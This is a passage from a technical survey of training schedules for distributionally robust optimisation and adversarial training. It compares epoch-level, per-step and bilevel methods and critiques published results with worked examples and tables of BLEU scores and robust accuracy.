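The plain maximum and CVaR have no such bound. Their uncertainty sets have corners, and the best weights can jump from one corner to another when two groups' losses cross. A chi-square ball of weights on two groups also has this problem, because it is a line segment with two ends.

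### Two groups with opposite needs

Let the losses of two groups be θ² and (θ − 1)². The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. For fixed weights q₁ and q₂ that sum to 1, the weighted loss q₁θ² + q₂(θ − 1)² is lowest at θ = q₂.

Suppose the model and the adversary take turns making full best responses, and the adversary may choose any mixture of the groups. At θ = 0 the second group has the higher loss, so the adversary gives it all the weight and the model moves to θ = 1. The first group then has the higher loss, so the adversary shifts all the weight to it and the model moves back to θ = 0. The worst loss is 1 after every epoch, four times the optimum.

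The weighted loss for fixed q is a lower bound on φ and is certain to equal φ only where the epoch starts. In the epoch that starts at θ = 0, the bound is (θ − 1)², which equals φ up to θ = 0.5 and is lower than φ after that. Training brings the bound down to zero at θ = 1, but φ is 1 there. Averaging the models from successive epochs gives the optimum, θ = 0.5, only because the example is symmetrical. If the second loss is 4(θ − 1)², the models still alternate between 0 and 1, but their average has a worst loss of 1, while the lowest possible is 0.44.

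A chi-square ball of radius 0.05 around equal weights keeps q₂ between 0.34 and 0.66. The model then alternates between these two values, and the worst group loss is about 0.43.

| Schedule | θ in the long run | Worst group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full best responses, any mixture | 0 and 1 | 1.00 |
| Full best responses, chi-square ball | 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Same ball, model moves 10% of the way per epoch | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.26 |
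| Full best responses, chi-square penalty with price 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Primal-dual updates with small steps | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the third row, the model moves only a tenth of the way to its best response before the weights change again. In the fourth, the penalty makes the weights a continuous function of the losses. Each round then halves the distance from θ to 0.5, giving θ = 0, 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625 and so on. With a penalty coefficient below ½, the distance would grow. The primal-dual update converges because the curvature of the losses in θ damps the circling seen with the objective θz.

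Zhou and colleagues state that iterated best response converges to the equilibrium of the game under mild assumptions. The example shows that losses convex in θ and an objective linear in q do not guarantee this convergence. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem for the plain maximum, where every epoch would train on a single language pair, and do not use their method there.

Their actual training is closer to the third row of the table. Their larger dataset has about 5 million sentence pairs, and each step processes 65,536 tokens (word fragments). If a sentence has about 25 tokens, an epoch takes about 1,900 of the 300,000 steps, so the adversary updates the language weights about 160 times and the model changes only a little between updates. On a smaller dataset of TED talks, their plots of the weights also show lasting trends. The adversary raised the weight of Korean throughout, although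 Korean had the most data. It raised the weight of Hindi early on and lowered it once the model had learned the language.

### The translation comparison

The main evidence for epoch-level updates comes from Zhou and colleagues' larger dataset, which pairs English with German, French, Tamil and Turkish. German makes up 49.9% of the data and Turkish 3.9%. All the robust methods that reweight languages used the same kind of baseline. The table gives mean BLEU scores over the four languages.

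| Objective | Schedule | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum | primal-dual | 23.38 | 19.01 |
| CVaR | hybrid | 23.97 | 19.82 |
| CVaR | epoch-level | 24.52 | 19.82 |
| Chi-square ball | primal-dual | 24.57 | 19.99 |
| Chi-square ball | epoch-level | 25.06 | 20.72 |
| ERM, extra sampling of small languages | – | 24.76 | 20.29 |

For the chi-square ball, the epoch-level schedule scored higher on all four languages in both directions. The largest gain was 1.09 points, for Turkish into English. The CVaR result is weaker evidence. In translation from English, the epoch-level schedule gained almost half a point on both Tamil and Turkish but lost as much on both German and French. The CVaR comparison is also with Oren and colleagues' hybrid, although Zhou and colleagues label that method primal-dual.

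Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for preferring epoch-level updates. The first is that the primal-dual method multiplies gradients by qᵢ/pᵢ. If Turkish had a weight of 0.2, for example, its gradients would count about five times as much as in ERM. This multiplication changes the effective learning rate from batch to batch, and the transformers they train are very sensitive to the learning rate. Resampling the data avoids these changes. The second reason is that data-loading software usually fixes the order of the batches once per epoch.

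The learning-rate explanation is plausible, but it is a reason to resample, not to update the adversary infrequently. A program could redraw its data every hundred steps, or draw each batch from the current q as Soma and colleagues do. Zhou and colleagues changed the update frequency and the use of resampling at the same time, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

The learning-rate schedule is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues halved the learning rate every 100,000 steps for their own method but decayed it with the inverse square root of the step number for ERM. I calculate from their settings that the average learning rate was about 2.7 times as high for their method. They don't give the schedule for the primal-dual runs. They also don't report variation between repeated runs, which matters for differences of 0.5 to 0.7 points. On the TED data, changing only the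 baseline moved the average by 0.84 points, from 21.37 to 22.21. I think the comparison is good evidence that the whole recipe works, but only weak evidence that an epoch is the right interval for updating the adversary.

### ALSO and the optimistic step

Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, favour updating the adversary at every step. They argue that an exact best response may emphasise examples the model has not learned yet early in training, and may later overfit to outliers. Their method, ALSO, combines exponentiated weights and a KL penalty with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

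In addition, ALSO takes optimistic steps, which replace the current gradient gₜ with the extrapolation 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. In the example θz with steps of 0.1, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one, and the distance to the solution shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

The convergence theorem applies to non-convex losses and does not require averaging the parameters. Feoktistov and colleagues infer that the worst-case objective is differentiable because the losses are smooth and the set of weights is compact. These conditions alone allow kinks, as in |θ|, but the KL penalty leaves only one maximiser, so Danskin's theorem gives the gradient. Reaching a gradient of length ε takes a number of steps and a batch size that are both proportional to 1/ε². When the penalty coefficient λ is small, the bound on the number of steps can grow like 1/λ⁴, so halving λ may multiply the bound by 16. The convergence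 theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and the experiments used fixed batch sizes.

The adversary in the group version of ALSO scores each group by a multiple of its total loss, whereas the one in group DRO uses the mean loss. If one group has 90 examples with a mean loss of 0.2 and another has 10 with a mean loss of 1.0, ALSO scores them 0.36 and 0.20, so it shifts weight towards the larger group, which already has the lower mean loss. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) avoids this frequency bias by tracking a running mean loss for each level of problem difficulty. It also leaves its weights unnormalised and treats the missing normalising constant as part of the step size, so the effective learning rate can drift as the weights grow.

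In the largest test, Feoktistov and colleagues trained networks on 14 tabular datasets, with 15 runs on each. ALSO weighted individual examples, so the problem of group size did not arise. It had the best mean score on 11 datasets and beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, on all 14, though often by less than the variation between runs. The largest clear gain was on a weather dataset, where the prediction error fell from 1.521 to 1.493.

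Feoktistov and colleagues conclude that removing the optimistic step makes performance significantly worse. Their tabular results only partly support this. On nine of the 14 datasets, the scores with and without the step differ by less than 0.0005, but on the weather data, removing it raised the error to 1.521, the same as AdamW's. The tests show that per-step updates can work well in ordinary training, but not which schedule is better, because they include neither Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm nor an epoch-level method.

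### When the network fits every group

The choice of schedule matters much less if the network can fit all its training data. One example is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained from θ = 0 on squared loss with linearly independent inputs. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so θ stays in their span, and only one point in that span fits every example exactly. Any sequence of example weights that brings all the losses to zero must therefore lead to the same model as ERM. *Contextures* (2025) treats group DRO and ordinary reweighting as versions of one procedure, with weights that change in group DRO and stay fixed in ordinary reweighting. In this linear example, both lead to the same model if they bring all the losses to zero.

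This argument does not apply exactly to neural networks, but it fits Sagawa and colleagues' finding that ERM and group DRO tied on CelebA. With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Robust training also brought almost no gain on MultiNLI, a text dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Stopping training before the networks could fit all the training examples made a large difference. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

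| Dataset | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation (any measure that limits how closely a model fits its training data) did not help ERM's worst group on the image datasets. A model that cannot fit all its training data makes errors on some of it, and under ERM those errors fall in small groups. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups, and regularisation makes its training results carry over to test data. The form of regularisation also matters, since a strong penalty on large parameters worked on both image datasets but not on MultiNLI.

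Even a regularised model can overfit its smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√nᵢ to the loss of group i before updating the weights, where nᵢ is the group's size and C is a constant. Like Zhou and colleagues' baselines, this term does not depend on θ, so it changes the weights but not the groups' gradients. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% under a strong regularisation penalty, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

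Sagawa and colleagues also tested fixed weights by sampling every group equally often. They prove that, in the convex case, some fixed weighting has the robust model among its minimisers. In the two-group example that weighting is (½, ½). For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. They give an example with two data points in which the robust model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting can lead to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

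In their experiments, with regularisation tuned for each method, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. These gaps are at most about twice their standard errors. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. So adapting the weights was clearly worthwhile only on MultiNLI, the text dataset.

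Regularisation also mattered in later work. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a group adversary. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, lowered the validation loss of every group. It also narrowed the range of group losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. This reduced the spread by about a third, although the paper describes it as roughly halved.

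*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO with DFR, a correction method that uses only a small subset of the data. Group DRO generally corrected the models better but took longer to converge. On one artificial dataset, it raised accuracy on minority examples from almost zero to about 50%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell.

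## Bilevel formulations and gradients through the adversary

In minimax training, the adversary maximises the same function that the model minimises, and Danskin's theorem depends on this. Some methods give the adversary and the model different objectives, and a gradient that holds the adversary's choice constant then omits a term that is usually not zero.

### The implicit term

A bilevel problem has an outer objective L for the model and an inner objective J for the adversary:

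```
minimise over θ:   Φ(θ) = L(θ, z⋆(θ)),     where z⋆(θ) maximises J(θ, z) over z in Z
```

If J = L, then Φ is the worst-case loss φ, so minimax training is the special case in which both players have the same objective. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the general bilevel form for adversarial training.

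When z⋆ is unique and changes smoothly with θ, the chain rule gives the full gradient:

```
dΦ/dθ  =  ∂L/∂θ  +  (∂z⋆/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z
```

The first term is the frozen gradient, which the ordinary training loop computes. The second is the implicit term. Its name comes from the fact that z⋆ usually has no formula, only an optimality condition. At an interior maximum that condition is ∂J/∂z = 0, which determines how the maximiser moves, as in the implicit estimator of Ablin and colleagues:

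```
∂z⋆/∂θ  =  − (∂²J/∂z²)⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂z∂θ
```

If the players share an objective, ∂L/∂z equals ∂J/∂z, which is zero at an interior maximiser z⋆, so the implicit term disappears. If their objectives differ, the term generally remains, because a point that maximises J is generally not a stationary point of L. The same distinction applies when z⋆ is on the boundary of Z. The gradient of J is then perpendicular to the maximiser's movement, so the term still disappears if the objective is shared, but it can remain otherwise because the gradient of L need not be perpendicular to that movement.

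The term can also vanish when J and L differ. If J is an increasing function of L, or differs from L only by terms that do not depend on z, the two have the same maximisers and the problem is still minimax. If z⋆ is at a corner of the set and does not move as θ changes, ∂z⋆/∂θ is zero for any objectives. In other cases, one has to compute the term or justify leaving it out.

### A penalty in only one of the two objectives

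Let the adversary maximise J = θz − z²/2, as in the earlier quadratic example, but let the outer objective be L = θz. The maximiser is z⋆ = θ, so

```
Φ(θ)            =  θ · θ  =  θ²,     with true gradient 2θ
frozen gradient =  z⋆  =  θ
implicit term   =  (dz⋆/dθ) · (∂L/∂z)  =  1 · θ  =  θ
```

Freezing the adversary gives the gradient θ, which is half the true gradient of θz at the worst case. But θ is also the exact gradient of θ²/2, the worst-case loss with the penalty included, so the training loop correctly minimises the penalised loss, even if its user believes it minimises θz at the worst case.

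Both functions have their minimum at θ = 0, so here the mistake only changes the speed of training. Adding (θ − 3)²/2 to the outer objective separates the minima. The frozen gradient is then zero at θ = 1.5, while Φ is lowest at θ = 1. Training that starts at θ = 1 moves towards 1.5 and lowers the penalised loss from 2.5 to 2.25, but Φ rises from 3 to 3.375. Someone who plotted only the loss on the adversary's points would think training had failed.

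If the inner problem includes a penalty, the objective whose gradient one claims to compute should include it too. Sinha and colleagues do this by stating their convergence theorem for the loss minus the transport cost.

Automatic differentiation can cause the opposite mistake in group reweighting. For example, if two groups have equal shares and losses of 2 and 0, and the KL penalty is scaled by τ = 1, the worst-case weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a program computes these weights from the current losses and differentiates the weighted loss without holding them constant, the groups' gradients have coefficients of 1.09 and −0.09. The negative coefficient pushes the easy group's loss up, because a higher loss there shifts the adversary's weight away from the hard group. Holding the weights constant restores the coefficients 0.88 and 0.12, and so does subtracting the KL penalty from the weighted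 loss before differentiating.

### An attack on the error instead of the loss

Robey and colleagues argue that the adversary in adversarial training should have its own objective. Training aims to reduce the classification error, but this error is 0 or 1 for each image and has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Up to a constant factor, this loss is an upper bound on the error. Minimizing the bound is a sound goal for the model, but an adversary can raise it without causing any error.

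An adversary that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that leaves the classification correct over one that causes an error. With ten classes, for example, one perturbation might give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the model still classifies the input correctly. Another might give the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51, which is an error. The adversary chooses the first because its cross-entropy is 2.21, compared with 0.71 for the second.

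Robey and colleagues' adversary maximises the margin instead:

```
M(θ, z)  =  max over wrong classes j of  [ score of class j − score of the correct class ]
```

A positive margin means a misclassification, so a perturbation that exactly maximises the margin causes a misclassification whenever any perturbation in the ball does. The training method, BETA-AT, searches for a margin-maximising perturbation separately for each wrong class, keeps the one with the largest margin, and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the perturbed input.

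That gradient step holds the perturbation constant, so BETA-AT omits the implicit term even though the two levels have different objectives. With two classes the omission is harmless, because the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^M), which increases with M. With three or more classes, Danskin's theorem no longer justifies the step. The missing term may be small, because pixels that stay at their limits contribute nothing to it, but this is not guaranteed.

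The table shows accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, at the checkpoint that performed best on validation data and at the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training.

| Training method (inner steps) | No attack, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (10) | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
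| TRADES (10) | 81.64 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART (10) | 78.80 | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT (5) | 87.02 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT (10) | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT (20) | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

With ten inner steps, BETA-AT loses 0.22 points of accuracy under 40-step PGD between its best and last checkpoints, while PGD training loses 6.46. The larger drop is robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images peaks and then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute its absence in BETA-AT to the corrected objective.

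Choosing the best checkpoint removes most of the advantage, leaving ten-step BETA-AT and ten-step PGD within a point of each other. The 20-step version is more robust, but with nine wrong classes it needs 180 input gradients per image, compared with 10 for PGD training. The extra searches might themselves reduce overfitting, and giving a cross-entropy adversary the same number of searches would show whether they do. The size of the effect also depends on the attack, because under APGD the PGD-trained network loses only 1.74 points.

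### A one-step attack with a known solution

Another reason to use the bilevel form is to describe exactly what a fast attack does. Zhang and colleagues replace the inner search by a problem simple enough to have a formula for its solution. Let z₀ be the starting point in the ball and d a direction of attack:

```
maximise over z in the ball:   d · (z − z₀)  −  (λ/2)‖z − z₀‖²
solution:                      z⋆ = project( z₀ + d/λ )
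```

If d is the sign of the loss gradient in z at z₀, this is a single signed step of size 1/λ from a random start, the attack used in Fast-AT. As with any signed step, the implicit term is zero almost everywhere, so Fast-AT follows the gradient of this simplified problem but not that of the true worst-case loss.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Fast-BAT, sets d to the gradient itself. The inner solution then changes with θ, and the implicit term matters because the inner problem contains a penalty that the outer problem lacks. With L = θz, z₀ = 0 and λ = 1, the inner objective is exactly θz − z²/2, and the full gradient is again 2θ.

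Only pixels strictly inside their limits contribute to the implicit term. When the attack objective is the training loss, Fast-BAT's version of the term is

```
(1/λ) · Σ over free pixels of  (∂L/∂zᵢ) · ∂/∂θ (∂L/∂zᵢ)
    =   gradient in θ of   (1/2λ) · Σ over free pixels of (∂L/∂zᵢ)²
```

evaluated at z⋆ with z⋆ held constant. The term therefore acts as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its free pixels. A program can compute it with one additional backward pass and never has to form a matrix of second derivatives.

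This formula ignores the curvature of the loss in z. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that ReLU networks are close to piecewise linear. When they included the curvature, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose only from 48.83% to 49.13%, and the time per epoch rose from 61 to 83 seconds.

The experiments compared Fast-BAT with other fast methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer residual network, 20 epochs of training and ten runs per method. The baseline with gradient alignment penalises differences in direction between the input gradients at nearby points. Accuracies are in percent, and each network's perturbation limit was the same in training and testing.

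| Method | No attack, limit 8/255 | AutoAttack, limit 8/255 | No attack, limit 16/255 | AutoAttack, limit 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 15.40 | – |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 61.4 |

Fast-BAT was the most robust at both limits and avoided catastrophic overfitting. It also kept input gradients aligned nearly as well as the method that penalises misalignment directly.

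Fast-BAT's performance probably owes little to the full bilevel gradient. The method has separate learning rates for the frozen gradient and the implicit term, and Zhang and colleagues' settings give the implicit term only about 0.5% of its proper weight at the smaller limit and 1% at the larger. Their derivation also ignores that the starting point z₀ depends on θ through a preliminary gradient step. In practice, Fast-BAT takes a frozen-gradient step with a stronger attack than Fast-AT's and adds a mild sensitivity penalty. This combination works well, but its success is weak evidence for following the exact gradient of a bilevel problem.

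Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT is not strictly bilevel, because its inner objective depends on a random starting point as well as on θ. Fast-BAT fits the definition for any fixed starting point, so the objection has little bearing on how well the method works.

### Treating the search as a fixed function

A search of T steps rarely finds the true maximum of a network's loss. Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, stop assuming that it does. They treat the search as a known function A(θ), which starts from a random point and takes T ascent steps, and they minimise the loss that it reaches:

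```
objective:   L(θ, A(θ))
gradient:    ∂L/∂θ  +  (∂A/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z
```

Both players share L, but the second term remains because A(θ) is not a maximiser. The calculation is the same as for Ablin and colleagues' automatic estimator, but here it gives the exact gradient of a different objective, which the search does solve. If the adversary runs several algorithms and keeps the best result, Danskin's theorem for a finite set applies to the choice among them.

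Fiez and colleagues report that differentiating through the adversary's search takes at most about twice as much computation as running the search and evaluating the loss. They prove that stochastic gradient descent comes within ε of stationarity, measured by the Moreau envelope, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. The guarantee does not require the loss to be concave in z, but it covers only the chosen search, so a stronger attack may still find a higher loss.

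It also requires the search's output to change smoothly with θ. Let s be the ascent step size, T the number of steps, and K a bound on how fast the gradients of L change. Fiez and colleagues show that the output changes with θ at a rate of at most (1 + sK)^T in general, sKT if L is concave in z, and K/μ if L is strongly concave in z with constant μ. Only the general bound grows exponentially with T.

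The two-peak example, L = 0.995z² + (θ + 0.005)z with z between −1 and 1, shows the effect of this growth. An ascent step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance from the minimum of L by 1.199. After 50 steps, the derivative of the output in θ is about 4,400 for starting points very close to the minimum. All other starting points end at 1 or −1, where the derivative is zero. A random sample will almost always miss the few points near the minimum, and the average computed gradient is then the same as with the adversary frozen. The average loss that the search reaches has twice that slope. The other half of its slope comes from starting points that switch from one peak to the other as θ changes.

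Projection makes the derivative of the attack's output discontinuous, so Fiez and colleagues' theory excludes PGD, and their adversarial training uses plain gradient ascent without confining the perturbation to a ball. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST against ten ascent steps, once with the full gradient and once with the frozen one. The full gradient gave higher accuracy under attacks by gradient ascent and by Adam. Since only the gradient differed, this is a cleaner test of the second term than the Fast-BAT comparison. But the network was small, and the result may not carry over to adversaries confined to a ball. In the same experiments the gradient's length did not grow exponentially with T, so the worst-case bound may overstate the growth for real networks.

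A second experiment used a GAN with one parameter per player, on which ordinary alternating updates cycle without converging. Restarting the adversary before every generator step made training converge with either gradient, and faster with the full one. Near the solution, the second term doubles the average gradient, so the frozen version would probably have converged about as fast with twice the learning rate.

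### Sampling the worst case

Sinkhorn DRO makes the worst-case distribution smooth by adding an entropy term to the transport cost. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, casts it as a bilevel problem with one inner problem per training example. With a price γ on movement and a noise variance v, the adversary replaces the example x by a random point z with density proportional to

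```
exp( [ ℓ(θ; z) − (γ/2)‖z − x‖² ] / (γv) )
```

As v goes to zero, the density concentrates on the single point that Sinha and colleagues look for in their penalised search. A larger v spreads the density over every region where the penalised loss is high. The sampled points are useful in themselves, for example as a stress test.

Wang samples from this density by Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with random noise added at each step:

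```
z  ←  z + s · [ (1/γ) · ∂ℓ/∂z − (z − x) ]  +  √(2sv) · (standard Gaussian noise)
```

The noise can carry z across a valley to a higher peak, so convergence does not require strong concavity, but the crossing may take a very long time. If the loss varies over a range B, the convergence constant in Wang's bound contains the factor exp(−4B/(γv)), and the number of steps grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that constant. With γ = 20 and v = 0.1, the values used for Wang's sample images, the factor is about 0.00005 when B = 5.

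Wang gives two training algorithms. The double-loop version picks one example, runs the sampler until its distribution is close to the target, and takes one step on θ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach a gradient of length ε is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies that number by about 64. The single-loop version keeps sample points for every training example, moves those in the current batch by one Langevin step, and updates θ with a running average of gradients. It avoids the long inner loop but must store all the points.

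The paper's introduction gives a rate of 1/ε⁴ for the single-loop algorithm, but its theorem proves only 1/ε⁶ times the ratio of training-set size to batch size, and assumes infinitely many sample points per example. The proven rate is therefore no better than the double loop's.

The formulation also contains the mismatch between θ and 2θ. Wang defines the outer objective as the expected loss under the worst-case distribution, without the penalty, but computes its gradient with that distribution held fixed. For ℓ = θz, γ = 1 and x = 0, the worst-case distribution is a Gaussian with mean θ and variance v. The expected loss is θ², with slope 2θ, while Wang's gradient formula gives θ. In general the omitted term is

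```
(1/γv) · covariance of ℓ and ∂ℓ/∂θ under the worst-case distribution
```

The algorithms are sound, because the frozen gradient is the exact gradient of the penalised problem that Wang starts from. Naming that problem as the outer objective would correct the statement, and the rates should still hold with a larger smoothness constant.

In Wang's experiments on MNIST, Sinkhorn training led to fewer errors than Wasserstein training at every attack strength. A variance of 0.1 worked best against weak attacks, and a variance of 1 worked best against strong ones. On CIFAR-10, even a variance of 0.01 helped, but a variance of 1 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

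### Replacing second derivatives with a penalty

When the objectives really do differ, the implicit term normally requires second derivatives of J. Penalty methods avoid them by letting z vary freely and charging for any shortfall from the inner maximum:

```
minimise over θ and z:   L(θ, z)  +  w · [ max over u of J(θ, u)  −  J(θ, z) ]
```

The bracket is zero when z maximises J and positive otherwise. Both of its parts use the same function J, and Danskin's theorem gives the derivative of the maximum, so the method needs only first derivatives.

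In the example with J = θz − z²/2 and L = θz, the inner maximiser is u = θ and the best z is θ − θ/w. The gradient in θ is

```
z + w·(u − z)   =   (θ − θ/w) + θ   =   (2 − 1/w) · θ
```

At w = 10 this is 1.9θ, and it approaches the true gradient 2θ as w grows. The difference between the two adversary points, multiplied by w, replaces the implicit term. The factor w also multiplies any error in u. With w = 100, an error of 0.01 in u changes the gradient by 1, so large weights require accurate inner solutions. If several points tie as maximisers of J, the joint minimisation also selects the one with the lowest L, which is the wrong choice for a worst case.

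*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to inner problems that are themselves minimax. One application is tuning the hyperparameters of distributionally robust training, where the outer problem chooses them and the inner problem trains the model against its adversary. The bracketed term becomes the duality gap, which is zero only when neither inner player can improve.

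Shen and colleagues' method does not require a unique inner solution. To satisfy the optimality conditions within ε, it needs about 1/ε⁴ exact gradient evaluations or 1/ε⁹ stochastic ones, up to logarithmic factors. The theory applies only when the inner objective is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the adversary's variables, which excludes neural networks. On a real dataset, Shen and colleagues report substantially higher worst-group test accuracy than an existing DRO method achieves.

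### Per-step, epoch-level and bilevel training compared

No published experiment appears to compare epoch-level and bilevel training on the same task. Epoch-level methods such as iterated best response adjust the weights of a few groups, while most of the bilevel methods above move data points. Zhou and colleagues tested epoch-level updates only against per-step methods and ERM, and the baselines for BETA-AT and Fast-BAT were also per-step methods. Group weights with a KL penalty would suit a direct comparison because the worst-case weights and the implicit term both have simple formulas.

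| | Per-step | Epoch-level | Bilevel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient computed | Frozen gradient at the adversary's current choice; exact for φ at a unique maximiser | Frozen gradient with weights from the start of the epoch; exact for φ only while those weights stay optimal | Frozen gradient plus implicit term; exact for Φ if the inner solution is exact and the term has full weight |
| Extra computation | One input gradient per search step; almost none for a few group weights | Almost none for a few groups | The inner search, plus second-derivative products, a backward pass through the search, or a second inner solution |
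| Extra memory | Little | One weight and one running loss per group | Every intermediate search point, or sample points for every example, in some methods |
| What must be tuned | Number and size of search steps, or the adversary's learning rate | Size of the uncertainty set, baseline losses, time between updates | Inner objective, penalty strength, weight of the implicit term |
| How it fails | Ties, low local maxima, minibatch bias | Stale weights; the model can swing between groups | Omitted or underweighted implicit term, very large derivatives, an objective that is not the worst-case loss |
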